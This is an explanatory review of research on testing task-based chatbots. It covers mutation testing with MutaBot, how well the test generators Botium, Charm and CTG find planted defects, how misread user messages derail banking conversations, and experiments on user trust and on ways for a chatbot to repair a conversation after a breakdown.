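In *MUTABOT*, Urrico, Clerissi and Mariani (2024) presented a tool that plants 24 kinds of defect in chatbots. They tried it on three Dialogflow chatbots, for appointments, home devices and nutrition, and used Botium to generate the tests. They ran each set of tests five times on the unmodified bots and discarded 29 tests that failed spuriously.

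MutaBot produced 173 mutants, and the researchers judged 49 of them equivalent. Botium's tests detected 43 of the other 124, or 35%. Scores for the three bots ranged from 28% to 37%, and the table shows their combined results.

| Part of the bot | Example of a defect | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | An intent is missing | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Intents | An ordinary intent becomes a fallback intent | 18 of 43 (42%) |
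| Conversation flow | The bot forgets the previous turn too soon | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Slots | The bot no longer asks for a required value | 0 of 17 |
| Accepted values and reply texts | A random string replaces an accepted value | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Botium's tests were best at detecting when a large part of the bot was missing. They missed every slot defect, including the one that made the transfer amount optional. A bank that relied on such tests could release a bot that no longer asks customers how much they want to transfer.

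*Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues, 2025) extends MutaBot to inject 11 kinds of defect into Rasa chatbots. Botium detected 48% of the mutants of a rock-paper-scissors bot, 77% for a food-ordering bot and 43% for a customer-service bot. These scores exclude 25 mutants whose conversation rules had become invalid or contradictory.

The higher scores don't show that Botium works better on Rasa, because eight of the 11 kinds of defect delete something, and missing parts were also the easiest defects to detect on Dialogflow. *Mutation Testing for Task-Oriented Chatbots* (Gómez-Abajo, Pérez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) introduces 19 more kinds of defect for the two platforms. Clerissi and colleagues report that Botium detected 46% of the Rasa mutants from that paper on average, and note that most of these defects are also deletions.

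Clerissi and colleagues traced the undetected Rasa mutants to three weaknesses. One is that Botium checked the intent but not the reply's content. In one mutant, the rock-paper-scissors bot could no longer store the player's choice. When the player typed "Paper", the bot replied "You chose None", but the test passed because the intent was correct.

Botium's conversations were also too short. The food-ordering bot should ask for an address when a customer chooses home delivery. A mutant without that question went undetected because no test got as far as choosing delivery. The tests also missed every change to the session timeout, since Botium doesn't test timing.

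The remaining weakness is that Botium relies on training phrases. It doesn't test slot values that no phrase mentions or intents that no phrase triggers.

### Recording the bot's replies

CTG, the tool built by Rapisarda and colleagues, addresses some of these weaknesses by talking to the bot while it writes the tests. It works as follows:

1. CTG starts from a small set of Botium tests, one per intent in the experiment.
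2. It looks up the alternative opening phrases in the bot's files and starts a new test for each.
3. It sends the opening message and saves the bot's reply as the expected reply.
4. If the bot asks for a value, such as the type of appointment, CTG creates a separate test for each value the bot accepts.
5. It continues until it has no more messages to send, then cleans up, for instance by deleting the test appointments from the calendar.

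Rapisarda and colleagues compared CTG with Botium and Charm on their seven Dialogflow chatbots. They counted a test as correct if it passed reliably when the bot behaved properly. They then used MutaBot to plant seven kinds of defect, leaving 97 mutants after they removed the equivalent ones.

| Chatbot | Correct tests: Botium | Correct tests: Charm | Correct tests: CTG | Mutants | Detected: Botium | Detected: Charm | Detected: CTG |
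|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Room reservation | 20% | 76% | 96% | 16 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Weather forecast | 64% | 82% | 60% | 13 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Currency converter | 82% | 76% | 100% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature converter | 73% | 47% | 100% | 16 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Appointments | 76% | 100% | 57% | 12 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| News | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
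| All seven | 61% | 82% | 95% | 97 | 46 (47%) | 44 (45%) | 55 (57%) |

The overall rates of 95%, 82% and 61% correct tests make the gap look wider than it was for a typical bot. The online shop and the room-reservation bot supplied 429 of CTG's 546 tests. If each bot counts equally, the averages are 88% for CTG, 83% for Charm and 74% for Botium. CTG had the lowest share of correct tests on the weather and appointments bots. This may be partly because a recorded forecast soon goes out of date, although all of CTG's tests for the news bot were correct.

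CTG detected the most mutants on five of the seven bots, counting a three-way tie on the currency converter. It detected two more than Botium on four bots and one more on the weather bot. It did better partly because it tried more slot values. On the news bot, it tested 56% of the topics a user could ask for, compared with 11% for the other two tools.

Larger test suites did not find many more defects. Charm's 106 tests detected 44 mutants, and Botium's 525 detected 46. On the online shop, Charm detected 11 mutants with 20 tests and Botium detected 10 with 196. One test is enough to detect a deleted intent, so testing 50 more phrasings of the same request adds nothing to the mutation score.

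The experiment also favoured CTG because CTG recorded its expected replies from the original bot before the researchers planted the defects. The 57% therefore measures how well CTG detects that a working bot has broken. CTG would probably find fewer of the faults in a new bot, because it would record faulty replies as correct.

### Untested fallback

Rapisarda and colleagues report that defects in fallback, such as one that turns an ordinary intent into a fallback intent, are hard for any current tool to detect. CTG and Botium each triggered 26 of the 35 intents in the seven bots, and each missed at least one intent in every bot. The intents they missed were mainly fallback intents and intents that depend on an earlier turn.

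Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Task-based Chatbots*, found the same gap in a more varied sample. They collected 1,788 Dialogflow chatbots from the code-sharing site GitHub and selected 185 for a collection called COD. Each bot in COD supports English, handles at least one intent and one type of slot value, runs its own code rather than only giving fixed replies, and has been starred (bookmarked) by at least one GitHub user.

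The researchers then picked ten COD chatbots at random and generated tests for them with Botium. Botium produced no fallback test for any of them. For three bots it also produced no greeting test, and for three it missed intents that need an earlier step. Ten bots are a small sample, but if Botium could test fallback in a quarter of the collection, a random ten would miss all of those bots only about one time in twenty.

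The earlier collection for Rasa, BRASATO, contains 193 chatbots selected in a similar way from 5,271. Masserini, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Assessment of Task-based Chatbots*, ran Botium on ten of them. They found missing intent tests in seven bots, poor coverage of slot values in six, and broken tests in one, where Botium had cut "New_Jersey" down to "New". They chose these ten for features such as external services and fixed lists of values, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole collection. They didn't count gaps in fallback testing separately, but Clerissi and colleagues report that these are particularly common on Rasa too.

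A developer can narrow the gap by writing examples of requests the bot should reject, using Rasa's out_of_scope intent or Dialogflow's negative examples. A test generator could then send those examples to the bot. But the bot would have trained on those exact sentences, so the tests would show only that fallback exists, not whether it catches new out-of-scope sentences.

### A larger study, planned in 2026

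Most of these experiments used between three and ten chatbots. Clerissi, Micucci and their co-authors have registered a larger study, submitting the plan for review before collecting data. They presented the plan in April 2026 at MSR, a conference on mining software repositories, and do not appear to have published results yet.

They plan to test 45 chatbots, 15 each from Rasa, Dialogflow and Amazon Lex, which is three times as many as in the largest earlier study. They will choose the bots with the most intents, slots and functions, spread over different subjects. The five tools are Botium, Charm, CTG, Tracer and Asymob TCG, which generates tests to reach a chosen level of coverage. The study has five questions:

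- How many of the generated tests run properly, and how many can the bot understand?
- How much of the bot's conversations do the tests reach, and how many mutants do they detect?
- How thoroughly do they exercise the functions behind the conversation, such as making a booking?
- How well do the tests tell right replies from wrong ones?
- How many tests are *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same bot?

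The tools don't all support the same platforms, which limits the comparisons. Only Botium will run on all three platforms: Dialogflow, Rasa and Lex. Charm and CTG will run only on Dialogflow and Tracer only on Rasa, so the study can't compare Tracer's LLM-written conversations with CTG's recorded ones on the same bot. Only Botium will be tested on Lex.

The plan to run each test five times may also miss some flaky tests. Both Dialogflow studies appear to include the same appointments bot, and each had 21 Botium tests for it. Urrico and colleagues ran the tests five times and discarded none, while Rapisarda and colleagues ran theirs 15 times and judged 24% of them wrong. Other differences, such as Botium's settings, could also explain these results.

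For the first question, the researchers may count a test as incorrect if its generated sentence unexpectedly triggers fallback because the bot can't process it. That is reasonable when the test has skipped a step, such as asking to convert money without giving an amount. But when Charm has reworded a valid request, the bot may be at fault, and the fallback would be a false rejection. The researchers plan to inspect errors by hand, so their figures for incorrect tests will depend on how they judge such cases.

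### Planted defects and real user sentences

A low mutation score is strong evidence that a set of tests is weak. Tests that never send an out-of-scope sentence can't detect a missing fallback intent or any false acceptances.

A high score is much weaker evidence that a bot understands its users. On the Taiwanese bank's chatbot, 88% of the failures came from ordinary requests in words the bot couldn't interpret. This can happen even when nothing is missing from a bot's design. Tests made from training phrases could detect every deleted intent and still contain none of the wording that customers use.

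A developer also cannot turn a mutation score into an error rate, because each mutant counts equally, whether its defect affects half of all conversations or one in ten thousand. The mix of mutants depends on the bot's design too, since a bot with 20 intents yields 20 mutants that each have one intent deleted, even if customers rarely use some of those intents.

It is also unclear how closely planted defects resemble real ones. Urrico and colleagues based theirs on plausible slips, such as swapping the names of two slots. In *A model-based solution for automated (Re-)engineering of task-oriented chatbots*, Pérez-Soler, Guerra and de Lara (2026) checked the designs of 291 Dialogflow and Rasa chatbots and found quality issues in 93.8% of them. But a design issue need not cause a wrong reply, so this doesn't show how often each kind of planted defect occurs in practice.

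Other planted defects would test the handling of user sentences more directly. None of MutaBot's defects changes the confidence threshold or removes a single training phrase. If a tester raised the bank chatbot's threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, the tests would detect the change only if they included a valid request that scores between those values, such as "my card's gone walkabout" at 0.52. If the tester lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, the tests would need an out-of-scope sentence that scores in the same range. Unaltered training phrases usually score much higher, so tests made from them would pass at either threshold. Misspelled requests and near out-of-scope questions from the bot's logs are much more likely to score between the two.

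## Experiments on what a misread sentence does to the conversation

Benchmarks count a misread sentence as one error, whatever happens afterwards. In a real conversation, it may delay the customer by a few seconds or trigger the wrong transfer, depending on what the bot does next and whether the customer notices.

### Two failures in the bank chatbot

Suppose a customer of the three-intent bank types "I sent 200 to the wrong account, can I get it back?" The bot cannot recall payments, so it should fall back. But the sentence looks like a transfer request, and the classifier accepts it as one with a high score. The bot stores 200 as the amount and asks which account to transfer from. The customer assumes the bot is tracing the payment and types "checking". When the bot asks which account the money should go to, the customer expects a refund and types "savings".

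| Customer's answer | What the customer means | What the bot stores |
|---|---|---|
| "200" | The size of the mistaken payment | Amount to transfer |
| "checking" | The account the payment left | Source account |
| "savings" | Where the refund should go | Target account |

All three are valid values, so the bot continues and asks whether to transfer 200 from checking to savings. A careful customer says no, but if a hurried one says yes, the bot moves 200 between the customer's own accounts, reports that the transfer is complete, and logs only a finished task. The customer may then believe that the money has come back and not call the bank while it can still recall the payment.

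A false rejection is easier to notice. Suppose the bot has a threshold of 0.7 and asks customers to rephrase when no intent reaches it. "My card's gone walkabout" scores 0.52, so the customer tries again with "it's vanished, I had it this morning". A person who had just heard about the card would understand this, but the bot reads each message alone and the new one doesn't mention a card, so it falls back again. The customer types "can I talk to someone?" Unless the developer has created an intent for that request, the bot falls back a third time. The customer then rings the bank or gives up, and the card stays active in the meantime.

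### Six turns at 5%

If a bot misreads 5% of messages, a conversation in which the customer sends six has a good chance of containing an error. When errors are independent, the chance that all six turns are clean is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

For ten turns it is 0.60.

Errors often are not independent. A customer who misspells one message will probably misspell the next, and a rephrased request can fail for the same reason as the original. A misread opening also changes how the bot reads every answer that follows it. Suppose the average error rate is still 5%, but the bot misreads half of the messages that come straight after a misread one. It must then misread only about 2.6% of the messages that follow a correct turn, and the chance of six clean turns rises to

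0.95 × 0.974⁵ ≈ 0.83

Conversations average 0.3 errors whether the errors are independent or clustered. If errors are independent, conversations with at least one error average 1.1. If errors are clustered, fewer conversations contain any, but those that do average about 1.8. A developer who knows only the 5% error rate cannot tell whether many customers encounter one error or a few encounter several in a row.

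The risk also depends on whether the user clicks or types. In the Taiwanese bank's log, 0.4% of button clicks and 25% of typed messages failed. At those rates, five clicks and one typed message would all succeed about 74% of the time (0.996⁵ × 0.75), with nearly all of the risk in the typed message. Six typed messages would all succeed only 18% of the time.

### Injected errors in a ticket-booking bot

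A conversation can also succeed despite an error if the bot or the user corrects it in time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happens in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*. Their bot booked cinema tickets for a simulated user with a goal such as two tickets for a particular film tomorrow evening. The simulated user passed its meaning to the bot as codes, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of them to imitate a faulty classifier. A conversation counted as a success if the bot booked tickets that met all the user's conditions.

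The experiments compared a bot that followed fixed rules with one that learned what to do next by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error over many simulated conversations with rewards for success. The error rates in the table apply to both intents and slots.

| Injected error rate | Rule-based bot: tasks completed | Learned bot: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 90% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% |
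| 20% | 12% | 76% |

The rule-based bot did badly even without errors, partly because it ignored users' questions. In one sample conversation it booked three tickets without saying which cinema they were for or when the film started, although the user had asked about both.

In the sample conversations, this bot asked six questions, about the film, time, city, date, cinema and number of tickets. If all six answers had to arrive intact, a 10% error rate would cut its success rate from 41% to 0.9⁶ × 41% = 22%, and a 20% error rate would cut it to 11%. The measured success rates were 21% and 12%. The close match is partly luck, because the researchers injected intent errors and slot errors separately and one message could contain both.

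The learned bot lost only 14 points at the highest error rate. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that such bots learn to double-check doubtful details with the user, which makes conversations slightly longer. In a small test, eight people from the researchers' own institution held 110 conversations, and the learned bot completed significantly more tasks than the rule-based one.

The researchers then varied intent errors and slot errors separately for the learned bot. Raising the intent error rate from 0% to 20%, with slot errors fixed at 5%, made little difference to its success. It also didn't matter whether the false intent was similar to the true one (asking about the cinema mistaken for asking about the film) or of a different kind (asking about the film mistaken for naming one). Raising the slot error rate over the same range, with intent errors fixed at 10%, clearly lowered success and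 lengthened the conversations. The most harmful error was a wrong value in the right slot, such as the wrong film title. The bot had trouble detecting this error, so it booked the wrong ticket or failed to book one. It did better when a value was missing, presumably because it could ask the user again.

These results don't show that wrong intents are harmless in a banking chatbot. Li, Chen and colleagues used "intent" for the type of message, such as giving a detail, asking for one or saying thanks. Every message belonged to the same booking task, so an intent error could not start the wrong flow. In the example of the mistaken payment, the wrong intent produces wrong values that look valid, which is the kind of error the simulated bot handled worst.

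An LLM-based bot faces a similar risk when it picks a tool. If it calls the balance tool for a question about interest, it gets a real balance back and may base its answer on that. An LLM can in principle work out from the customer's next message that it chose the wrong tool, whereas a scripted flow usually waits for the next slot value. Researchers could test this with the 2017 design by replacing the right tool with a wrong one in a known share of turns and counting how many tasks the bot still completes.

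### A failed task and the user's trust

Simulated users don't get annoyed, so testing how a misread sentence affects users' mood takes real people. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people in the UK use a real intent-based chatbot for a fictitious bank. Each person had three tasks, and the bot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none, depending on the group.

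The researchers also varied how much was at stake. They had 63 other people rate 60 banking tasks, based on the intents of a commercial chatbot, for complexity, risk and the need for personal treatment. From these they chose three high-criticality tasks (a cash machine has kept your card, there is an unknown transaction in your account, you want to insure your car abroad) and three low-criticality ones (loan interest rates, scheduling automatic payments, the cost of changing bank). Each participant received one of the two sets, which made eight groups of 30 to 36 people.

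The breakdown was a scripted false rejection, so participants couldn't complete the task whatever they typed. When a participant reported an unknown transaction, the bot apologised and asked, "Did you mean: make a transaction?" After the participant's next message, it asked for different, shorter wording. After the following message, it said that it couldn't help and sent the participant to a questionnaire.

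After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they could depend on, rely on and count on the bot for that task. At the end, they answered the same questions about the bot in general. The table shows the average overall ratings.

| Tasks | No breakdown | Breakdown in first task | Breakdown in second task | Breakdown in third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
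| Low criticality | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Every participant who experienced a breakdown had one failed task and two successful ones, yet a failure in the last task reduced overall trust about twice as much as a failure in the first. Følstad and colleagues suggest that people may remember the latest task best, or that the successes after an early failure may restore trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a later failure is both more recent and followed by fewer successes.

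Trust in the bot for the task at hand, by contrast, fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 after a breakdown, whenever the breakdown came, and returned to between 5.0 and 6.1 after the next successful task. *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots* (Law, Følstad and van As, 2022) reported an earlier experiment in which lost trust also did not carry over to the next task.

Emotions followed the same pattern. On nine-point scales, participants' pleasure fell from between 6 and 7 to between 3.8 and 4.9 after a breakdown, and their sense of control fell about as far. Both returned to roughly their starting level after one success. The position of the breakdown did not significantly affect the size of these drops. How excited or calm people felt hardly changed, except in the group whose high-criticality breakdown came last. People most often said they felt frustrated or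 annoyed after a failure, and some said they felt relieved or reassured after the recovery.

Criticality had no significant effect on overall trust or on how far it dropped. Before the conversation began, though, participants said they were less likely to use a chatbot for the high-criticality tasks. Nobody in the experiment had really lost a card or found a strange payment, so the null result is weak evidence about customers who have. Other features of the tasks may also have affected trust. In the high-criticality group without a breakdown, trust fell from 5.9 to 4.5 after the unknown-transaction task, although the bot had understood the request. For an outgoing payment, it answered that a representative would get in touch.

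The data suggest that a recent failure can lower people's ratings of chatbots in general, not just of the bot that failed. After the experiment, participants also rated their satisfaction with customer-service chatbots in general. The average was 4.6 and 4.4 in the two groups without a breakdown, and it fell steadily the later the breakdown came, to 3.8 and 4.0 in the groups where it came last. The researchers had assigned people at random, so their earlier experiences with chatbots should have been similar. The groups are small, so chance may explain some of the decline.

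Trust probably recovers less in real life than it did in the experiment. Participants had to finish all three tasks, but customers can leave, as many of the Taiwanese bank's customers did, and those who leave after a failure have no later success to restore their trust. The experiment also guaranteed that the next task would succeed, and no participant had two breakdowns. The failing bot never carried out a wrong action, so the results don't show how people feel when they discover that a chatbot moved their money by mistake.

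### Asking the user to rephrase

Two experiments compared ways of recovering after a misunderstanding. *Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 203 crowd workers saw pairs of scripted chats and said which chatbot they preferred and why. In the banking script, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, but the bot's best guess is that the customer wants to add a credit card. The bot then uses one of eight repairs. The customer's next message solved the problem in half of the scripts and failed again in the other half. The researchers collected 1,624 comparisons after excluding 137 people who failed attention checks.

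In the newer experiment, *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues showed each of 150 Dutch speakers screenshots of customer-service chats with three repairs: asking the customer to rephrase, offering options, and handing over to a person. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Repair | Satisfaction | Trust in the chatbot | Attitude to the brand |
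|---|---|---|---|
| Ask to rephrase | 5.51 | 5.02 | 4.81 |
| Offer options | 5.61 | 5.28 | 5.12 |
| Hand over to a person | 5.73 | 5.57 | 5.62 |

Asking the customer to rephrase came last on every measure, although the differences in satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance. The differences in brand attitude were significant, and so were those in trust until the researchers added participants' age to the analysis. The loss of significance may be an artefact, because this kind of analysis tests the effect for a person aged zero unless the researchers first centre age on its average. Only 17% of participants ranked rephrasing first. Participants called it annoying, and some feared an endless loop of failed attempts, while others liked that it could be faster than waiting for a person.

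A customer who is asked to rephrase has to fix the sentence without knowing which words caused the trouble. Ashktorab and colleagues tested a repair that shows the customer the words the bot didn't recognise. It ranked above a plain request to repeat and second overall. Participants said it taught them how to talk to the bot, though some thought less of a bot that couldn't understand simple words. This repair may suit misspellings better than out-of-scope requests.

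### Offering likely intents

Participants in the 2019 experiment clearly preferred a short list of likely intents, ending with "none of the above", to each of the other seven repairs. They liked it even when the conversation failed. They found it quick, and one valued having an explicit way to say that the bot was on the wrong track. In the 2023 experiment, about as many people made it their first choice (42%) as chose handover (41%).

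Neither experiment measured whether customers complete more tasks when shown a list. The researchers scripted the customer's side of the conversation and its outcome, so a list could never fail by leaving out the right intent, as lists do in practice. The Taiwanese bank's figures give a rough idea of how good a list must be. A quarter of typed messages failed there, and a second attempt at a failed sentence probably does worse than average. Because clicks almost never fail, a list that includes the right intent three times out of four would therefore do at least as well as asking again.

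When a request is out of scope, every option the chatbot lists is wrong, so "none of the above" has to lead to something useful, such as an explanation of what the bot can do. A single wrong suggestion may be worse than a list because it leaves the customer nothing to choose from. The breakdown Følstad and colleagues tested began with a single wrong suggestion, so part of the frustration they measured may come from how absurd that suggestion was.

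Operators don't necessarily use the repairs that people prefer. Braggaar and colleagues also examined 100 real conversations with a public transport organisation's chatbot and found breakdowns in 69 of them, with 117 repairs in total. The bot handed the conversation over 57 times, asked the customer to rephrase 31 times and offered options 8 times. It may have offered options so rarely because developers have to check the list of options after every change to the bot.

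### Asking a question

Ashktorab and colleagues found no significant preference between a confirmation question and a repeated prompt. Participants thought confirmation was polite and liked that the bot checked before acting, but some disliked the extra turn. People with more chatbot experience were more likely to favour confirmation.

That test may undervalue confirmation, because every script began with a bot that had low confidence and no script let it carry out a harmful action. In the example of the mistaken payment, the classifier is confident, so a bot that offers a list or a handover only when scores are low would offer neither. Its question before the transfer is the only protection left. Under the cost rule for thresholds, an extra question does much less harm than a wrong action, and better wording can make the question more useful. "This will move 200 between your own accounts.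 It won't recall a payment" gives the customer a better chance of spotting the error than "Do you want to transfer 200 from checking to savings?"

A *clarifying* question asks for the information the bot needs to choose, for example "Is your card missing, or did a shop refuse it?" Neither experiment included one. Schneider and colleagues would reserve such questions for sentences with an unclear purpose, which were rare among the smartwatch assistant's fallbacks. When the purpose is clear, they recommend carrying out the request if a second classifier can identify it, or explaining that the assistant doesn't support it. They did not test whether users then got what they wanted.

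### Handing over to a person

The two experiments' results on handover seem to conflict. In the 2019 scripts, handover ranked last of the eight repairs when the customer's next message solved the problem, and second when it didn't. In the 2023 screenshots, every request was resolved, yet handover led to the most trust and the most favorable attitude toward the brand.

Different measures probably explain much of this. Ashktorab and colleagues asked people to choose between two chatbots, and a bot that hands an easy question to a person looks unnecessary. Braggaar and colleagues asked about trust and the company, and a company that provides a person may look better even if the bot doesn't. When their participants ranked the repairs directly, handover did no better than offering options. The requests may matter too, since the 2023 chats were about a cancelled subscription, a refund and an invoice,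 and people said they preferred a person for complex questions. Their main objection to handover was the wait.

Both results are consistent with having the bot offer likely intents after the first failure and a person after the second. The Taiwanese bank's log also fits that order, since customers there became more likely to leave for good at the second failure in a row. Nobody in these experiments waited for a person to answer, so the ratings of handover don't reflect the delay, which is its main drawback for the customer. If the queue is twenty minutes long or the office is closed, the customer with the lost card needs the bot to offer another way to block it.
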